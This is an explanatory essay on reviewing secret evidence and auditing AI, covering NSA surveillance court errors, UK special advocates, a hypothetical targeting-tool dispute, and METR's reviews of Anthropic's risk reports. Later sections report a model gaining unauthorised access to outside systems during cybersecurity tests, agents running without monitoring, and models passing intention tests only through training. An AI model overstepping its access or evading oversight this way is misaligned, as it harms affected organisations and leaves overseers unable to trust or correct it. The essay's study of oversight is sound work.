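The judges may uphold an exclusion based on the classified information alone. Anything they cite from the private part of the record stays under seal, and the section bars ever releasing it to the company. The section also does not provide for an unclassified summary or a cleared lawyer to argue the company's side.

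If a secret memo accused Heron's integrator of sending data abroad every night, the integrator would never learn of the accusation, so it could not explain, for example, that its software was only checking a licence. The record also covers only what the official relied on, so if the agency had tested the software and found nothing wrong, but the official ignored the test, the judges might not hear of it.

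When a section 1327 case ends, the court returns the record and every copy to the government. The public would then depend on the government to keep and release the evidence, as the Air Force eventually did with the *Reynolds* report. The section also leaves the government's other privileges intact, so the government could presumably still argue that some evidence is too secret even for the judges to see.

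Hardly anyone has tested these rules. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) states that the company knew of no earlier designation under the provision used against it. Anthropic's own case does not seem to have depended on secret evidence.

The older defence procurement law may give a company even less recourse. When the government uses that law to limit disclosure, no federal court can review an action taken "under such authority", according to *233.102 General* in the DFARS, part of the Pentagon's purchasing rules. That phrase might cover only the decision to withhold information, or also the decision to exclude the company. On the broader reading, a company could lose its right to a hearing because the government had kept its reasons secret.

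### What the surveillance court was told

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves surveillance in secret, and its judges can read highly classified material. In May 2006 it allowed the National Security Agency (NSA) to collect telephone records in bulk. The records showed which numbers had called each other and when, but not what anyone said. Nearly all the records belonged to people who were not being investigated. In return, the NSA promised to search the records only for numbers it had specific reasons to link to particular terrorist groups.

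The NSA had also built an alert list, which the court's order did not mention because the government's application hadn't. The Department of Justice's *Memorandum of the United States in Response to the Court's Order* (2009), now declassified, explains how it worked:

1. Each day, software compared the new call records with a list of numbers that interested counterterrorism analysts.
2. If a number that met the court's standard appeared in the records, the system could automatically trace its contacts, their contacts and so on, up to three steps.
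3. If a number that nobody had approved appeared, the system alerted staff, who decided whether it met the standard. The system did not trace its contacts in the archive unless it did.

The breach occurred in the first step, because the software searched the new records for every number on the list, approved or not. On 15 January 2009, only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list were approved.

The court first heard of the alert list in August 2006, in a report stating that all the foreign numbers on it had met the standard. The NSA repeated that description in its later reports until December 2008. The December report also gave the list's size as 27,090 numbers, but that was the number of approved entries in a separate record of the agency's decisions.

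General Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, told the court that nobody had meant to mislead it. The order restricted access to "archived data", which NSA staff took to mean records already in the database that analysts searched, so they thought the order didn't cover newly arriving records. The agency lawyer who drafted the first report misunderstood the list, and asked colleagues to make sure everything in the draft was "absolutely true". The main reviewer from the operational side thought the lawyer's description was legally correct and didn't change it. Alexander added that "there was no single person who had a complete technical understanding" of the system.

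Some employees did know that the list contained unapproved numbers. Alexander named people who knew or may have known since 2006. Five of them were on the distribution list for the court reports, though he said they may not have read the reports. The mistake came to light on 9 January 2009, when Justice Department lawyers visited the NSA for a briefing on the programme. The lawyers knew what the government had told the court, and NSA staff told them what the software did. The government notified the court six days later.

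### What the judge did about it

Judge Reggie Walton wrote in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* of 2 March 2009 that the NSA's reading of "archived data" "strains credulity". That reading would have let the agency avoid the rule by choosing where to store the records. He concluded that the court had from the start approved the programme on the basis of "a flawed depiction", and that the privacy rules had never worked effectively.

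The alert list was only one of the problems. Over five days in April 2008, 31 analysts searched the records using 2,373 unapproved foreign numbers, without realising they were searching those records. The NSA retrained them and changed its software, but two other analysts then searched with 280 unapproved numbers. In February 2009 the agency discovered that its use of another tool had been breaking the rule since 2006. Walton wrote that nobody inside or outside the NSA could say with adequate certainty whether the agency was complying.

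He let the NSA keep collecting the records because the government had repeatedly told the court that they were vital. But analysts could no longer search them for intelligence without the court's permission in each case, unless they had to act immediately to save a life. He also required a report on the agency's review of the whole system. A court with the power to stop a programme can impose conditions like these even when it doesn't fully understand the technology.

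Walton's March order did not end the violations. In September 2009, after finishing its review, the NSA told the court about more mishandled data, according to Homan and Kincaid's (2014) case summary for the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The public could not read the order until 10 September 2013, according to the ACLU's *Order from the Foreign Intelligence Court* (2013).

The NSA found that none of the 275 intelligence reports it had produced from the archive came from tracing an unapproved number, so the harm to individuals may have been small. But Alexander conceded that the agency's error had kept the court from judging for itself whether the NSA was following the court's orders.

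A judge with more technical knowledge would probably not have found the error by reading the reports, because they were wrong but clear and consistent. Checking the list itself would have exposed it. About 89% of the numbers had no approval in January 2009, so an inspector who picked three at random and asked for their approvals would have had a 99.9% chance of finding at least one that had none. The inspector would have needed access to the real list and the right to choose the sample, but little knowledge of software.

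### What legislators, inspectors and auditors can get

An inspector inside the agency could have made that check. The NSA's inspector general reviewed the controls on the phone-records programme in September 2006, less than four months after it began. The reviewers had access to the alert list, but Alexander wrote that the agency's internal oversight concentrated on whether analysts traced contacts only from approved numbers. The agency believed the rule applied at that step.

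In 2026, classified military AI is subject to the same access rules as other classified work. The National Security Act requires the president to keep the congressional intelligence committees fully and currently informed of intelligence activities. For the most closely held military programmes, the defence secretary can omit details from the regular reports and give them only to the chair and senior minority member of each defence committee. Those few members could learn that an agency was using Heron to choose targets but have no technical adviser they were allowed to discuss it with.

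The Pentagon's inspector general can examine classified systems. However, the defence secretary may block an audit or investigation involving certain secrets to protect national security, and must then tell Congress why. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, can normally sue for records that an agency refuses to hand over, but not for records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. Even an auditor with the right clearance might therefore depend on the security agency's cooperation to study how it uses Heron.

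Congress may also learn of problems late. The declassified phone-records papers are stamped with two provisions on reporting to Congress and the date 5 March 2009, which suggests that committees received them three days after Walton's order and nearly three years after the programme began. The ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), a brief supporting Anthropic, argues that the mechanisms for enforcing surveillance law are weak and open to abuse. Both civil-liberties groups campaign against mass surveillance, but the phone-records case supports their claim that the mechanisms are weak.

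Hegseth's notices about Anthropic gave Congress an incomplete answer about military AI, though not an outright refusal, because they left out the required discussion of milder measures. Classification does not explain the omission, since the government later made its whole record public. Any committee member could have found the gap by comparing the notice with the law, which is available on websites such as CustomsMobile, and could have asked for the missing discussion without a clearance or any knowledge of AI.

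## Which procedures bring classified evidence into a review, and how well do they work?

The port worker's case depends on a classified field report, so the public can't check it the way they can compare a public notice with a public law. Someone who read the report could see that Heron dropped the word "unconfirmed", but only the worker can explain that the alleged smuggler is his landlord. Courts have tried several ways to combine what both people know without making the classified information public.

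### Disclosing whatever is not classified

The least demanding procedure gives the affected party the unclassified part of the file. Ralls, an American company owned by Chinese nationals, bought four companies set up to develop wind farms in Oregon. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases for security risks, stopped construction, and the president then ordered Ralls to sell. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit held that the president's order deprived Ralls of its property without due process, according to Justia's *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investments* (2014).

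The court required the government to tell the company about the official action, give it the unclassified information behind the decision, and let it rebut that information. Jones Day's *DC Circuit Holds That CFIUS Must Provide Due Process* (2014) notes that Ralls had no right to the classified evidence. *DC Circuit Decision in Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS*, by the law firm Morgan Lewis, adds that a company still cannot challenge the president's finding that a purchase threatens national security.

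Mondaq's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review* reports that when the case returned to the lower court, the government gave Ralls a voluminous unclassified file and claimed executive privilege over only parts of two documents. But this procedure is less useful when the decisive fact is classified. If the port worker's file held forty unclassified pages of shift rosters and one classified summary that mentioned his landlord, he could read all forty pages without learning that anyone had mentioned his landlord.

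Relying on *Ralls*, Anthropic argued unsuccessfully in the D.C. Circuit that the Pentagon should have disclosed the factual basis for its designation before acting.

### Substitutes in criminal trials

American criminal courts can go further under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980. Congress passed it partly because defendants could threaten to reveal secrets at trial unless prosecutors dropped the charges.

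Before trial, the government can privately ask the judge to let it remove classified details from the documents it gives the defence, or replace them with a summary or an admission of the relevant facts. A defendant who wants to use classified information must give notice, and the judge then holds a hearing to decide what is relevant and admissible. The government may again offer a substitute, which the judge must accept if it gives the defendant "substantially the same ability to make his defense" as the original. If no substitute is good enough and the attorney general still objects to disclosure, the judge can dismiss the charges or impose a smaller penalty, such as striking a witness's testimony.

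If prosecutors charged the port worker with smuggling, an adequate substitute might say that an unconfirmed report linked him to a named man, without revealing the informant's identity. But if a government lawyer wrote the substitute from Heron's summary, it would repeat the summary's error, so the judge would have to compare the substitute with the field report. The Act covers only criminal cases, so the worker couldn't use it when he sued the agency.

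### Clearing the party's own lawyer

A lawyer with a security clearance can sometimes read classified evidence that the client is not allowed to see. American courts have allowed this in terrorism prosecutions and in Guantánamo detainees' challenges to their detention. The lawyer still represents the client and can keep talking to him, but must not reveal the classified evidence.

That is hard to do. If the port worker's lawyer read the file and then asked him who his landlord was, the worker could infer something about its contents from the question alone. Sir Duncan Ouseley, a retired High Court judge, considered the idea in the Ministry of Justice's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022). He thought it would divide lawyers from their clients, who might press them to reveal what they had read, and would embarrass lawyers who failed the vetting. British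 judges had not used it for national security material in the cases he reviewed, though one judge left open the possibility of using it for two documents.

### Special advocates

Britain instead appoints a special advocate, a cleared lawyer who argues for the excluded person but is not that person's own lawyer. The idea came partly from Canada. In *Chahal v. United Kingdom* (1996), Britain wanted to deport a Sikh activist to India as a security threat. An advisory panel had seen the secret evidence, but he had no lawyer before the panel and knew only the outline of the allegations. The European Court of Human Rights found this inadequate and pointed to Canada, where a cleared lawyer could question witnesses in the person's absence. Britain created a tribunal with special advocates in 1997.

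In 2007, Canada's procedure for detaining and deporting foreigners as security risks did not include special advocates. That year, in *Charkaoui v. Canada*, the Supreme Court ruled the procedure unconstitutional, citing the British system as one of the fairer alternatives. Canada's Parliament introduced special advocates in 2008.

British courts could not use secret evidence in ordinary civil claims until the Justice and Security Act 2013 allowed it. Under that Act, a closed material procedure runs as follows:

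1. A party, usually a minister, asks the court to declare that secret evidence may be used. The judge has to be satisfied that this would serve the fair and effective administration of justice.
2. One of the government's law officers appoints a special advocate, who can talk freely with the excluded person and that person's usual lawyers.
3. The government gives the special advocate the secret material. After that, the advocate needs permission to communicate with them.
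4. The advocate goes through the material and argues that particular items should be disclosed in full or as a gist, an unclassified summary.
5. At a closed hearing, the advocate can cross-examine witnesses, call evidence and make arguments.
6. The judge writes an open judgment, and a closed one containing any reasons that must stay secret.

The third step causes most of the difficulty. At their first meeting, the port worker's advocate could ask him anything but would have no reason to ask about his landlord. After reading the file, the advocate would need permission to ask. The worker could still write to the advocate, who could acknowledge the letter but not reply to it without permission. Canadian special advocates also need a judge's permission to discuss the case once they have seen the secret evidence.

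When a case has two special advocates, one partial solution is for one of them to delay reading the material and keep talking to the client. Another is for a judge to approve a question that points towards an issue without revealing it. For example, the worker might be asked to list everyone he had paid in the past three years, which would include the landlord along with the supermarket and the phone company.

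### How much must the excluded person be told?

A special advocate can do little for someone who doesn't know the allegation. In *A and Others v. United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights examined the cases of foreigners whom Britain had detained without trial as suspected terrorists. Some knew they were accused of meeting named suspects on particular dates, so they could try to show they had been elsewhere. Others knew they were accused of raising money for terrorism, but the government had withheld the evidence linking the money to terrorists. The court ruled that detainees must know enough to give their special advocates effective instructions, and that general assertions were not enough if the case against a detainee rested mainly on secret evidence.

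Four months later the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied that rule in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (No 3)* (2009). The case concerned control orders, which could confine suspects to their homes for much of the day without a trial. Lord Hoffmann thought the European court's ruling was wrong and might destroy the control-order system, but he considered himself bound to follow it.

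The minimum can force the government to either disclose secret material or weaken its case. If a judge refuses permission to withhold an item, the minister may still keep it secret but can't rely on it, and may have to concede a point that the item would have helped the other side prove. Ouseley found no case in which the government had withheld material after being refused permission.

The *AF (No 3)* minimum does not cover everyone. In British courts, people facing severe restrictions on their liberty are entitled to the most information. In *Tariq v Home Office* (2011), a dispute over an employee's security vetting, the Supreme Court did not require the same disclosure. Three Afghans who said they had been British informants and wanted help to move somewhere safer did not get that disclosure either, although they said their lives were in danger. The port worker has lost a pass but can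 still go where he likes, so a British court might well tell him less than it would tell a man under a curfew.

The rules for opening up secret material are still developing. In *Witness IIA126 v Chair of the Independent Inquiry Relating to Afghanistan* (2026), the High Court considered what test applies when special advocates ask to move closed material into the open case. Some of the evidence was subject to tighter restrictions than ordinary closed material.

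### What the Ouseley review found

Ouseley reviewed the first five years of the 2013 Act, during which parties made 54 applications to use secret evidence. He concluded that the Act was broadly working as Parliament intended. Without it, courts would have excluded the secret material altogether, much as American courts do under the state secrets privilege.

Campaigners against arms sales to Saudi Arabia benefited from the procedure. They lost in 2017, when the judges said the closed evidence supported the minister's decision, but won on appeal in 2019. Ouseley thought the appeal had depended on closed material, because the court would otherwise have presumed that officials had acted properly.

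Abu Zubaydah, whose request for testimony failed in the United States, has also sued the British government for damages. In January 2021 a court allowed secret evidence in that claim with both sides' consent. The procedure has let the case proceed, but it was still unresolved in June 2025, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Report on the use of closed material procedure* (2026).

According to the same report, parties made 13 applications in the year to June 2025 and courts granted 16, including some made in earlier years. The Ministry of Justice counted 38 applications and 28 grants in the previous year. No court revoked permission in either year. Cases can take years. In January 2016, the Northern Ireland police applied to use secret evidence against two people claiming wrongful arrest, and the court dismissed their claims in spring 2025.

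Ouseley was most concerned about support for the special advocates. Training had nearly stopped during the review period, and a promised searchable database of closed judgments did not exist. The High Court kept these judgments in a secure library, but no special advocate, government lawyer or judge had used it.

The advocates also told him that their power to call expert witnesses was largely illusory. They had used it in only one case, the Afghan informants' claim. The lack of expert witnesses matters in disputes about AI because a lawyer who reads a table of error rates may not know that the engineers tested the wrong version of the model.

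The government also objected to special advocates attending settlement negotiations, even though all but one of the damages claims that had ended were settled. As a result, only the government's lawyers in the talks knew how strong the secret case was. The advocates said the government often blocked their messages to claimants about the merits, particularly optimistic ones. A claimant deciding whether to accept an offer might therefore hear only the pessimistic assessments.

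Ouseley recommended letting special advocates attend mediation and speak privately to the government's side. The government rejected this in the Ministry of Justice's *Closed material procedure* (2024), saying that mediation deals mostly with open matters and takes place in rooms unsuitable for secret material. It accepted several smaller changes, including letting special advocates submit their own secret grounds of challenge.

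### The advocates' protest

By then many of the special advocates had lost patience. Parliament had required a review as soon as practicable after June 2018, but the government's response took almost six years, as the special advocate McCullough complained in *Washed-up* (2024). In April 2024, 25 special advocates, including 16 senior barristers, told the attorney general that they would take no new appointments until the government fixed the system, the Law Gazette reported. McCullough had explained in *Secret Justice* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2024) that poor support for special advocates makes the process more unfair to the excluded parties, who may not know it.

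The advocates stand to gain from better funding, but Ouseley had found merit in their complaints. McCullough acknowledged that refusing new work disadvantaged people who needed an experienced advocate.

A dispute in 2026 concerned special advocates' independence. On 20 January, government legal staff entered a special advocate's office and took sensitive papers from her safe, some of them legally privileged. The papers came from a different case, and she had used them successfully in closed hearings for her current client. According to Matrix Chambers' *Judgment on Government Legal Department Removal of Sensitive Material from Special Advocate* (2026), the judge ruled that special advocates are bound by the ordinary court rules on disclosed documents, which generally restrict the use of one case's documents in another. *Al-Libi v Home Office & others* (Chamberlain, 2026) recorded that the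 incident had alarmed special advocates well beyond that case. Whatever the rule on reusing documents, special advocates cannot prepare confidently if their opponents' colleagues can open their safes.

### Advisers to the US surveillance court

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has had a panel of security-cleared outside advisers since 2015. The court must appoint one when a case raises a new or significant question of law, unless it finds an appointment inappropriate, and it may appoint one for technical help. The adviser assists the court and does not represent the people under surveillance, who can't give instructions because they don't know about the case.

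The court publishes how often it appoints advisers, but the count is a poor measure of their usefulness. A low number could mean that few cases raised new questions or that judges seldom wanted help. An adviser also would not have exposed the NSA's alert-list error without access to the list itself.

### Why results do not settle the matter

Outsiders can't judge how well special advocates work from how often claimants win, because the evidence that would show whether the losing claims were sound is secret. Suppose two courts each hear 100 claims involving secret evidence, and claimants win 20 in each. In the first court, only 20 claims were sound, and the special advocates proved all of them. In the second, 40 were sound and the advocates proved half, so 20 claimants lost even though their claims were sound.

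Settlements are also hard to interpret. Ouseley pointed out that their terms are confidential and that nobody knows what would have happened to the same claims without the procedure. The government may settle because its case is weak, or because a trial would cost more than the claim.

Individual cases can be more informative when the secret later comes out. A leaked British dataset identified a judge and a journalist from Afghanistan, and the government excluded them from a secret relocation scheme. Special advocates challenged the exclusion in a closed court and won in 2024, though the two Afghans did not know the case existed. The court published its judgment nearly 16 months later, in August 2025, according to the Administrative Court Blog's *Divisional Court publishes CLOSED judgment in successful challenge* (2025). Doughty Street Chambers' *Secret Court of Appeal judgment addressing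 the Afghan data leak* (2025) describes a later case in which the Court of Appeal heard a group of appeals about the leak without the appellants or their usual lawyers knowing.

The 2024 victory shows that a special advocate can win without instructions, at least when the dispute concerns a government policy whose flaws appear in the government's own papers. It is weaker evidence about cases like the port worker's, where only the excluded person knows the answer.

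These publications are also relevant to a disagreement over whether to publish old closed judgments. The Bingham Centre's *Submission to Closed Material Procedures Review* (2021) called for periodic checks on whether closed judgments could be published. Ouseley opposed this, fearing that parties would try to reopen their cases and that the public would gain little. But if a judgment was wrong, the chance to reopen it is a strong reason to publish. Once the evidence was no longer secret, researchers could also ask losing parties whether they could have answered it, which would measure the procedure's failures more directly than a win rate.

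### A dispute over a targeting tool

Like the port worker, an AI provider may be able to explain a result that it isn't allowed to see. The design proposed below is for such a case. Its parts have precedents, but the full arrangement does not appear to have one.

Suppose an army uses a classified tool, built on Heron, that reads scouts' reports and lists possible targets. In a secret evaluation of 200 reports, the tool dropped the word "unconfirmed" from 14 and listed the sites as confirmed targets. The army bans Heron's provider from defence work, and the provider challenges the ban in court.

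Companies in Britain can already have special advocates. LetterOne, an investment group that the government had ordered to sell a broadband company, had two in *L1T FM Holdings UK Limited v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (Farbey, 2024). LetterOne lost, and its appeal over compensation also failed, according to Global Sanctions' *UK Court of Appeal rejects Letter One's appeal on compensation under A1P1* (2025). In the targeting case, the court would add a security-cleared technical expert, independent of both the army and the provider's competitors.

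| Who | What they receive | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | The evaluation, the reports and the expert's full results | Order more tests, decide what to disclose, and rule on the ban |
| Special advocate | The same material | Challenge the evaluation and ask permission to put questions to the provider |
| Technical expert | A working copy of the tool, its settings, and the reports without informants' names | Run tests and question the army's engineers |
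| Provider | A gist of the fault, the version and settings tested, and the expert's main findings | Suggest explanations and further tests, and answer the findings |
| Public | The open judgment, including whether an expert tested the tool | Examine the reasoning, and read the rest if the secrecy lapses |

The gist would tell the provider that Heron had removed expressions of doubt from some long reports when running inside the army's software, but would leave out the sites and the scouts' words. From that, the provider's engineers suspect that the army's software cuts off long reports before they reach Heron, so a warning on the last page never arrives. They have seen another customer make the same mistake, and they ask the expert to check.

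An expert with only a summary of the evaluation could not tell whether Heron or the army's software caused the errors, because the summary would list the errors without the text that Heron received. With a working copy on an isolated machine, the expert runs the same 200 reports twice, first with the army's settings and then with the full text. The first run repeats the 14 errors and the second produces one, so the army's software caused most of them. The expert should also test a fresh random sample, since the army may have picked unusually difficult reports, and should repeat each test because a language model can answer the same request differently.

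One error in 200 doesn't show that Heron is accurate enough, because the true error rate could still be slightly above 2%, which may be far too high for choosing targets. The provider therefore sees this finding in general terms and can reply before the judge rules. Any engineers it has with security clearances could see more, but they might then be unable to explain the result to its executives, as with Google's cleared team in Israel.

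The army might object that a working targeting tool is too sensitive to give to an outsider. Using old reports from a finished operation would reduce the risk, and the expert could work on the army's premises. Some risk would remain, and few people have both the clearance and the skill. Publishing the error rate might also be unsafe if an enemy could use it to learn which reports confuse the tool.

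British courts could probably do much of this under their present rules, since special advocates can already call experts. An American court hearing a challenge under the 2018 supply-chain law would have more trouble, because section 1327 lets only the judges see the classified record. Congress would probably have to amend that section before an expert or a special advocate could see the record.

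The court would also have to decide what to do if the army refused to let the expert run the tool. It could follow the British rule for evidence that a minister refuses to disclose, and bar the army from relying on the evaluation.

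## What can outside reviewers conclude from partial access to an AI company?

An outside safety reviewer usually works at the AI company's invitation. The company decides what the reviewer may read, and often how much of the review the public may read. By contrast, a court can penalise an army that hides a targeting tool from an expert.

### What each kind of access permits

Suppose a reviewer wants to know about Heron's habit of dropping the word "unconfirmed".

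| Access | What the reviewer can do | What it could reveal about Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Check whether the company's argument holds together | Its scores on news articles, but not the log of faults |
| Black-box testing | Send inputs and count failures | How often it drops the word from the reviewer's own reports |
| Internal records and staff | Read logs, question engineers, and compare private documents with public ones | Who knew about the fault, since when, and what they did about it |
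| Model weights | Measure activity inside the model, or retrain it to see what it can do | Whether the model registers the word before leaving it out |

No single kind of access in the table replaces the others. A reviewer who has Heron's weights but not the provider's records would not know whether anyone at the provider checks how the model behaves. If reviewers can see the records but can't use the model, they have to trust the provider's test results.

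In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued that auditors need to go beyond black-box testing. An auditor who can only send inputs has to guess which ones will cause failures, and may miss rare failures. An auditor with the model's weights can calculate which changes to an input push the model towards a bad answer, or retrain the model briefly to see whether it has a harmful ability that it normally refuses to use. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see code, data and internal test results. Companies worried about leaks could have auditors work on their premises, or let them run tools on the weights remotely without giving them a copy.

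More recent proposals focus on records and staff. In July 2026 METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, set out what outsiders should investigate after an AI agent acts against human intent, what access they might need and how they should share the findings. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so.

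Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that access is the main obstacle. An auditor needs a claim to verify, and AI companies make few claims about losing control of their models that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. The benefits office could count how many summaries left out a decisive fact, but nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. A model may also do well on a test of its intentions only because training taught it to pass such tests.

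### METR reads the August risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers models up to 15 July. In one part, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. Misalignment means a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the harm from whatever problems remain.

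*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's assessment on 20 October. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but did not change its conclusions.

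METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. A conclusion based on limited capabilities becomes less reassuring as models improve, because the same training and monitoring might not be enough for a more capable successor.

The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the methods behind it would have detected a higher risk. A clean result from such methods is weak evidence that nothing is wrong, as is a clean report from the committee that could read only some of the agency's files. METR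 therefore based its agreement mostly on what it thought the models could do, and not on Anthropic's failure to find serious misalignment.

METR (2026) had reached a similarly mixed conclusion in May about the part of Anthropic's February report that covered AI automating research. It agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR instead based its agreement on its own tests and on the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research. A reviewer can endorse a company's conclusion while rejecting its argument, and a headline that reports only the endorsement omits that criticism.

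### What could a reader of the public version conclude?

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read the public version and wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was moderately reassured, provided that Anthropic had not left out the worst. The public version did contain some embarrassing admissions, including that agents with access to sensitive resources had at one point run without monitoring or restrictions.

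METR could partly check Mowshowitz's condition. The missing examples made the monitoring look worse but did not change the overall rating. So a careful public reader would probably have reached the same rating as METR, but would have overestimated the monitoring. That mistake may have mattered little for the July models. It would matter more for a later model capable of serious harm, because preventing that harm would depend more on the monitoring.

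A public version can mislead in this way even if the company has a good reason for every omission. Suppose Heron's provider tests its monitor on 40 cases of bad behaviour, and the monitor catches 30. The provider withholds eight of the ten misses because describing them would help an attacker. Public readers see 30 catches in 32 cases, a success rate of 94% instead of 75%. The examples most dangerous to publish are often those that show where a safeguard fails, so removing them makes the safeguard look better.

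In the public version's section on automated research, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public sentence was accurate, but it left out the uncertainty about the estimate, much as Heron does when it shortens a field report.

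### More access, less on the page

On 15 October, five days before METR's lightweight review came out, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting employee-like access. A Japanese news article, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), reports that the team's six members have company hardware, desks and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis.

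METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal training metrics, and talked to researchers who could explain them. It neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had before late 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times as fast.

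METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy on increasingly capable models, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa reports that METR thought the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

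So Anthropic redacted nothing from the review based on one document, but a great deal from the assessment based on months of access. A reviewer who sees more has more confidential information to protect, so the public may get a better-informed conclusion but see less of the evidence for it. The deeper access changed METR's conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

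A company can also learn about itself by preparing for an outside review. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. A configuration error had connected the tests to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that, while assembling records for METR in August, staff found transcripts that the search had missed, and that these contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, from which software selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found no other case as serious as those four. METR's request helped uncover an incident that no disclosure rule could have revealed in July, because nobody at Anthropic knew about it then.

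Critics doubt that METR is independent enough to review Anthropic. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) notes that METR has disclosed close social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also considers METR too small, and notes that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has granted. METR's criticism of the monitoring and the survey suggests that these ties have not made it an uncritical supporter. But outsiders cannot tell how a reviewer without such close ties would have judged the redacted evidence.

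### Vouching for a secret finding

Recent findings in cryptography posed a similar problem of trust. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rest on different mathematics.

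*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026) reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the United States had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and that it concerned algorithms now in use. The agency, too, saw no immediate threat.

This may be enough for a bank's head of security to act on. To decide whether to replace the bank's encryption sooner than planned, she needs to know that the problem is real and that the new standards avoid it, but she doesn't need the method. Because nobody has named the algorithms, though, she can't tell from the confirmation which of the bank's systems to replace first. She also can't check the claim that there is no immediate threat, which depends partly on what other laboratories have discovered in secret. Anthropic and OpenAI point out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research.

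The value of the British confirmation depends on what the agency received. If the Americans shared the mathematics, British cryptographers could check it step by step, and their agreement would amount to a second test. If they shared only the conclusions, the agency mostly passed on someone else's judgement. The companies' own plans also support the claim, since both are bringing forward the replacement of their own cryptography by years, to the first half of 2027, which they probably would not pay for if they did not believe it.

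A little over four months earlier, Anthropic had published findings that outsiders could check for themselves. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) named the two algorithms the company had attacked and described the attacks. One was HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents. Anyone with working attack code can run it and see whether it recovers the secret key. Neither attack affected systems in use, so publishing them carried much less risk than publishing the December findings would.

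Vouching works better for a mathematical flaw than for a company's level of risk. Cryptographers who read the same correct proof should agree that it is correct, but METR's staff read the same internal evidence about Anthropic's research and disagreed about its pace. METR estimated from benchmarks that the speed-up was about 1.9, but other assumptions, most of which fitted the data about equally well, gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When a reviewer vouches for a judgement like that, readers need to know how the reviewer reached it and who on the team disagreed.

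### Who has to act on an audit?

METR published its review of the risk report's misalignment section fourteen weeks after the latest date the report covered, and its review of the section on research two weeks later. Reviews this late can improve the next report but cannot delay the models they discuss. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but those regulators have legal powers, while METR can only publish and persuade.

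*Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes earlier checks. A model must now pass one review before it moves from research to internal use and another before release. The first review matters because a model can help build its successor before the public knows the model exists. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough.

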